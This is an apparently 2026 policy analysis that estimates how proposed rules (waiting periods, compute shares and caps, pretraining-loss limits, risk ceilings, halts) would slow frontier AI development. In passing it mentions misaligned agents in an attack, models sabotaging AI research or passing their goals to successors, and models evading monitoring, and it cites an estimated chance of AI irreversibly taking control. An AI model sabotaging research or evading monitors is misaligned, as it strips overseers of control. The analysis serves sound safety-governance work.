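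The studies collected by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen link regulatory uncertainty to lower research investment, less risk-taking and, in some cases, fewer patents. Firms may scale back long-term investment even when current rules are light. Some get more involved in policymaking or keep their plans flexible, which is easier for large companies. None of the studies examines a frontier lab, and one concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which affects firms partly by making it harder for them to raise money. The findings make it reasonable to look for hesitation at the labs, but they don't show how much to expect.

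In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market, some lab executives told Politico that the administration's ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). The complaint is plausible, because a letter that arrives three days after a launch is harder to plan for than a quarterly report. However, executives can resent uncertainty and still build as fast as they can, so their spending is better evidence of a slowdown than their complaints.

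### Whether spending shows any hesitation

Sales of AI chips had not slowed by the autumn. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use, had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. That quarter began about six weeks after the order against Anthropic. Its total revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Customers order chips well in advance, so some of these sales reflect decisions made before June.

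Two weeks after the midterms, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter. Revenue would still grow by 12%, though that is slower than 20%. A forecast of total sales can't show whether any slowing comes from politics, supply or the company's own caution.

The stock market reacted more strongly. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq fell more than 5%, losing over $2 trillion in value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to fear of a crackdown on AI and data centres. The timing weakens that explanation, because shares had risen on the Wednesday, when investors already knew the result. Reuters gave a second cause, doubts that the huge spending on AI would pay off. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, puts the losses over the following days at $2.5 trillion. Such a fall makes it more expensive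 for companies to raise money by selling shares, but it isn't itself a cut in investment.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, kept its plan to spend $37–39 billion in 2026, and its chief executive said he expected no effect from the change in politics (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026)). He had reason to reassure shareholders, and with seven weeks of the year left, the company must already have committed most of the money. J.P. Morgan Asset Management thinks data centres planned for 2028 onwards are the most exposed, because their builders still need permits, power and finance. If uncertainty is delaying investment, the delays should appear first in those later projects.

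Rules on land and electricity are more likely to slow frontier AI progress than rules on models. Voters backed tighter limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, and Democrats who favour limits won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new governors to slow construction. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity.

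Technology analyst Dan Ives assumes a smaller loss. According to 财联社's *“蓝潮”拖累AI基建扩张速度？* (2026), he expects about 10% of the 800–1,000 planned American data centres not to go ahead, and considers a harsher case in which developers cancel 30% over the next 18 months. Even then, he expects the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Restrictions that cut the computing power a lab adds each year by 30% could slow the frontier more than all the compliance work now required by law. Suppose the lab's computing power would otherwise have doubled every year. After one year, it has 85% of what it would have had. Under the earlier assumption about resources and progress, it loses about 16 days of progress in the first year and 37 in the second. With a 10% cut, it loses about five days in the first year.

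These figures probably overstate the loss for the leading labs. The labs can outbid other customers for existing capacity, and Ives thinks companies that already own data centres will benefit from the limits. They can also build in other states or abroad. The cut would take time to have an effect, because data centres that open next year are already under construction.

### What forecasters assume about regulation

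The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will automate its own research, so readers can check whether its dates moved with policy. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It gave only technical reasons, such as faster growth in METR's time horizon. In August, two months after the government's interventions, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed, moving slightly earlier.

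The largest move, also towards earlier dates, came on 10 November, a week after the midterms. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic influenced them most. Their methods extrapolate measures such as the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of research tasks that AI performs, and none of the methods they list includes a term for new laws.

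The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so the election couldn't have changed it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. She thinks the midterms raised, from 15% to 25%, the chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it until 2028. Her overall forecast for 2027 falls from about 60% to 53%, but the conditional figure she publishes stays at 70%. The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown possible and urges an industry-wide pause. Anyone who quotes its date without the condition is assuming that no effort to slow down will succeed.

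Investment forecasters disagree about how much weight to give regulation. Because of the election, Ives now expects growth in the big technology companies' capital spending to peak in 2027, rather than in 2028 or 2029 as he had previously forecast. Aditya Bhave of Bank of America argues that demand, not regulation, determines how long the spending boom lasts, and he expects its momentum to hold for the next 12 months (格隆汇's *美银美林：AI资本开支周期由需求而非监管驱动，未来12个月增长动力完好* (2026)). Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that other analysts also expect robust spending in 2027.

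Bhave's forecast ends at about the time Ives expects growth to peak, so their views are closer than they look. Neither man is forecasting capability. If spending growth peaked earlier, labs would still have more computing power each year, and the effect on frontier capability would depend on how much they need new chips to keep improving their models.

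## Rules strong enough to slow the frontier, and what models predict

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for the US to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, could do catastrophic damage. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within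 hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five principles, two of which would limit the speed of progress.

Most of these proposals would restrict what a lab does with its own models and chips before it sells anything. No legislature has enacted one, so estimates of their effects come from modeling and rough calculations.

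### A temporary halt

The simplest design stops all work on making frontier models more capable, including internal ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the employees' letter, recommends a halt as a stopgap while officials prepare rules that would let training resume. The government could enforce it by requiring labs to use all their computing power for inference, or running finished models to answer requests, for outside customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. Since no experiments would be allowed, an auditor would not have to judge what an experiment was for.

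A halt would delay each lab by slightly less than the length of the halt, because engineers could still look for more efficient ways to run existing models, and labs could use training data they had generated beforehand. If such preparation saved a lab one month after a six-month halt, the delay would be five months. AI Futures Project staff think the US government could order a halt today with little setup.

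### Minimum shares of computing power

A looser version would let some research continue. Labs would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities.

Outside auditors with extensive access to each lab would check how it used its chips. Labs would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, so that serving customers did not become a form of research. They would publish the results and code from their safety work, with approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. AI Futures Project staff suggest starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once they can see that the work produces safety findings without much capability progress.

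In their model, these shares start when labs reach what they call an Automated Coder. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. They also assume published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so the lab would in effect have 10% for capability research.

The elasticity used earlier for compliance costs gives a rough estimate of the effect. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. Cutting that to 10% leaves it with 10/64, or about 16%, of its former research computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lab progresses at (10/64)^0.5, or about 40%, of its former pace, so a year's progress takes two and a half years. With an elasticity of 1, the pace falls to 16% and the same progress takes more than six years. An elasticity reasonable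 for a 1% cut may be wrong for an 84% cut, so these figures show only that the slowdown would be very large.

The rule would also affect revenue, because Dean and Larsen's lab uses about 21% of its computing power for customers and would have to find buyers for more than three times as much, probably at lower prices. Because the limits are percentages, the research allowance would grow with the lab's stock of chips. If that stock doubled every year, 10% of it would equal all the computing power the lab originally used for research after about two years and eight months. AI Futures Project staff therefore want the government to measure capabilities directly, including those of internal models, and adjust the percentages.

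Their main reservation is that a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They think extra time is most valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more useful safety research.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another design restricts which models may assist with AI research, rather than restricting chips. AI Futures Project staff suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under that rule, researchers in December 2026 could use only models from about March or earlier, which would exclude anything released since Claude Mythos Preview.

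The public would then usually get a model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build the next one, the reverse of present practice. The rule would also delay when AI systems become able to sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their goals. To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety work.

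Amodei proposes a similar but much shorter waiting period. Developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh reports that Anthropic also voluntarily postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

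*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures with the AI Futures model, which simulates how progress changes as AI takes over more of the research. The two milestones it considers are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
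|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer period also assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's text covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab could make many small improvements without waiting.

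Earlier work on compulsory reviews offers a check on the two-month figure. If AI would otherwise fully automate AI research at the end of 2027, a two-month delay stretches 12 months of work to 14, a 14% slowdown. The review formula gives the same slowdown for a 75-day wait in a 90-day release cycle if work on the next model has to stop for a fifth of the wait, a share that seems plausible.

Postponing a training run seems to matter much less. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Researchers can spend those six weeks improving algorithms and reinforcement learning, and can use the idle chips for other experiments. Counting Anthropic's postponement as six weeks of lost progress would therefore overestimate its effect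 about fifteenfold.

Critics who want AI development to stop consider Anthropic's 14 days trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models come between the start of self-improvement and people's loss of control. Even if a lab learned nothing during each wait, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to abandon the project whether or not its competitors do.

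### How much AI contributes to research

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on how quickly AI is improving at research. If this year's model is barely more useful for research than last year's, using the old one slows progress only slightly.

Suppose a lab's pace of progress is proportional to the help its researchers get from AI, and that this help doubles every d months. A lab that must use models L months older than its best one then starts at

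2^(−L/d)

of its unrestricted pace. The table compares a world in which the help doubles every six months with one in which it takes two years.

| Age of the models | Help doubles every 6 months | Help doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 99% |
| 90 days | 71% | 92% |
| 9 months | 35% | 77% |

The formula overstates the slowdown because progress also depends on the supply of chips, which using older models doesn't reduce. It also applies only when the rule first takes effect, because once progress slowed, nine-month-old models would be less far behind the newest ones.

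AI Futures forecasters hold something close to the first view and use their own median assumptions in the model. A reader who expects AI to contribute little to research should expect the nine-month rule to have a much smaller effect. AI Futures Project staff regard this as an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would have less reason to oppose a rule they expect to have little effect.

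METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This makes the left-hand column more credible than it would have been in 2025, but the estimate covers one company over about a year and doesn't show whether the help from AI will keep doubling.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Slowing progress is only a means of reducing danger, so AI Futures Project staff also considered limiting the danger directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would cause a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a set level.

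Their example starts from an assessment that, at full speed, AI would go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task in 18 months, with a 75% chance of irreversibly taking control. They suppose that the rule could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a limit of 1% per company per month gives roughly that result. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and

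1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42.

By comparison, they note that the Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They call their own limit "enormously high", but think even this might be very hard to meet when models are changing so fast.

A forecaster can't tell from such a rule alone how long the delay would be. A lab with strong evidence that its next model was safe could train it immediately, while one that caught its models trying to sabotage their successors might have to withdraw them and wait until it had fixed the problem. Labs would also have a reason to adopt safer but less efficient methods, such as designs that keep a model's reasoning readable.

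Amodei's related principle of "pacing the frontier", as Parekh summarises it, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In August, AI Futures staff's best guess at the ideal system was a risk ceiling. By December they opposed basing limits on companies' safety arguments for now, and Lifland favoured capping the computing power that labs use for AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use, because he trusts officials' contested judgements more than the companies' own.

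This design needs observers inside the labs. In September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists from groups such as METR who would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their presence alone should cause little delay, since they mainly observe and report, but without them a government could hardly tell whether a lab was obeying a limit on its internal research.

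### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that labs use pretraining loss as a common measure. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a value of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.69, or about 2. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5.

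*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at values of about 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks that before labs cross the first common limit they should, for example, develop a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

A limit of this kind could soon take effect. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by 0.156 per year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 per year before then. At the recent rate, OpenAI would pass through Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in under seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

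The measure needs adjusting before different labs can share it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The second model's loss per token is 24% lower. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

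Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of the effect on progress. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year because labs were getting better at everything that follows pretraining. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

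If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The recent frontier rate of 14 points a year would fall to about 7, and a 14-point gain would take 23 months instead of 12. The ends of the interval give 16 and 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer, particularly because labs that could not improve pretraining would work harder on other methods.

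Kaplan made the same point in his reply on 4 December. He thinks the shift could be dangerous as well as fast, because a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks models practise on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

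Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests using these measures alongside Amodei's waiting period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from labs needing less compute for the same result, which a limit on loss would catch, unlike a limit on compute.

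### Hard caps on compute

Governments could also cap the computing power anyone may use. The cap might apply to the operations in a single training run, a developer's total operations in a month, or the number of chips a developer owns. Officials could enforce it through cloud providers, a chip registry, or devices on the chips that count operations.

A cap on single runs stops labs from training larger models, but they can still improve their algorithms. Suppose labs would otherwise triple the size of their biggest run every year, while better algorithms also triple what they get from each operation. Their effective compute would grow ninefold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Capability usually rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would be half as fast under the cap. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have slowed Anthropic even less, because most of its 2026 models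 used less compute than that.

A tighter cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original researchers used and how powerful their hardware was.

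Most of the 36 algorithmic improvements took little compute to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements took negligible compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Even if a government had capped each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, or at the computing power of eight H100 chips, researchers could still have developed about half of the improvements. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

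He expects this to change somewhat. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028, and caps at that level might slow research. Such caps would be 10 to 100 times below what labs used to train frontier models in 2025, so tightening caps would ban frontier training long before they stopped a typical algorithmic experiment.

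The study probably understates how much compute the research needed, because papers rarely report failed experiments and leading labs keep many discoveries secret. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The result is harder to apply in late 2026 mainly because people did the research Barnett studied, while AI systems running on chips now do a growing share of it. A cap on all of a lab's computing would therefore limit its number of AI researchers as well as its experiments, and could slow algorithmic progress far more than the 36 improvements suggest.

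### Comparison with the laws in force

The table compares the proposals with existing law. The delays for existing laws come from the earlier estimates of compliance costs. Each pace listed is a share of the pace without the rule.

| Rule | What it limits | Reaches internal work? | Expected effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mostly nothing directly; they require frameworks and reports | Yes, through those frameworks and reports | Hours of delay a year |
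| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Sale of models that don't meet the duties | Disputed under the Act; yes for the Code's risk assessments | Hours a year from paperwork |
| China's Interim Measures | Launch of public services | No | None directly |
| 14-day waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | Yes | About 2–4 weeks, depending on the milestone |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Same | Yes | About 2–5 months, depending on the milestone |
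| Nine-month rule | Same | Yes | 35–77% of the pace at first |
| 70% and 25% minimum shares | Computing for capability research | Yes | 16–40% of the pace |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Quality of pretraining | Yes, except later training | At least about half the pace, if open-weight results transfer |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Compute per run | Yes | About half the pace, if size and algorithms matter equally |
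| Ceiling on assessed risk | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Yes | Depends on the evidence of danger |
| Temporary halt | All capability work | Yes | Nearly the length of the halt, for the labs it covers |

The estimates of larger slowdowns are less certain than the estimates for existing laws. The models of existing laws assume small changes to labs that otherwise carry on as before. The larger slowdowns involve conditions that no lab has yet experienced, and companies might respond in ways the models leave out, such as moving research abroad.

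### Checking compliance

Most of these rules require someone to separate capability research from everything else, which is difficult. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or product improvement. AI Futures Project staff agree that a regulator would struggle to make this distinction because labs know much more about the work than outsiders do. They propose requiring publication instead. A lab gains little from using experiments to secretly improve its models if its competitors can read the results.

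If a lab must publish the algorithms it uses in safety research, though, it may refuse to use its best ones, and research on inferior models may be less useful. The proposal therefore includes exceptions and an appeal to auditors. A halt avoids this problem, while the nine-month rule still requires auditors to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research.

Companies may also try to game whatever measure the government chooses, so most of the proposals combine several measures with inspection.

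A risk ceiling is more exposed than a limit on computing power to pressure on the people who apply it. Labs would have a strong interest in convincing assessors that their models were safe, and some assessors may hope to work at those labs. An official could also use a subjective assessment to punish a company he disliked. Averaging several assessors' estimates reduces the influence of any one of them but doesn't help if they all face the same pressure. Limits on computing power are cruder, but they treat every frontier company alike, and it is easier to prove that a company broke them.

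### Safety without a slowdown

Some measures make AI safer without limiting its capabilities. Labs can protect their weights from theft, test models thoroughly and monitor agents while continuing to train as fast as they can. In Amodei's account, the danger depends largely on how people build AI, which leaves room for policies that change methods instead of speed. Legal liability is one such policy, because a developer could respond to it by improving safeguards without delaying its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, whether or not they have complied with AI legislation.

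A risk ceiling would also permit fast progress wherever the evidence supported it, so a breakthrough in safety research could, in principle, let labs move faster than they could under a fixed waiting period. Lorica argues for tracking AI's share of the work of building models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, at least as closely as model performance.

Serious safety work takes staff and chips from capability research. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. If these staff made up a tenth of the company's research resources, the company would lose about 19 days of progress a year, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The teams they joined might eventually recover some of that time by preventing incidents that would have stopped work.

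People who favour pacing mostly accept that good safeguards help but doubt they are enough. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but would be woefully inadequate for superintelligent ones. Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, so that alignment research can catch up. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, and that current models are far better to study.

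### China and the limits of a national rule

The most common objection to American limits is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs are about four to eight months ahead in capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese labs would have no new American models to distill or discoveries to use.

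This limits how far a purely American rule could delay the global frontier. Suppose American labs stopped for two years and Chinese labs matched them after one. The frontier would stand still for the first year and then advance at whatever pace the Chinese labs could manage. The two-year stop would therefore delay the frontier by 12 to 24 months, depending on that pace. The table's figures for a single country's labs overstate the effect on the frontier if the rule lasts long enough for foreign labs to overtake that country's labs.

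Supporters reply that the United States could slow down within its lead and speed up again if China came close. They also argue that racing ahead doesn't secure the lead. The AI Futures Project says American labs can't yet protect their models from a major government's spies, so China might obtain a powerful model soon after an American lab built it. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead allows reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills endorsed by Amodei that would restrict China's access to chips.

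Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether a lead of a year or less is long enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which only an international agreement could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology offers great benefits.

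The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could delay the frontier by years or possibly decades, but each side would need reliable ways to check the other's data centres. Inspectors might monitor network traffic or require hardware changes that let chips run finished models but not train new ones. If the agreement later collapsed, the chips accumulated in the meantime could make progress extremely fast. So far Amodei can point to a more modest step, an incident-reporting hotline that the White House has established with China.
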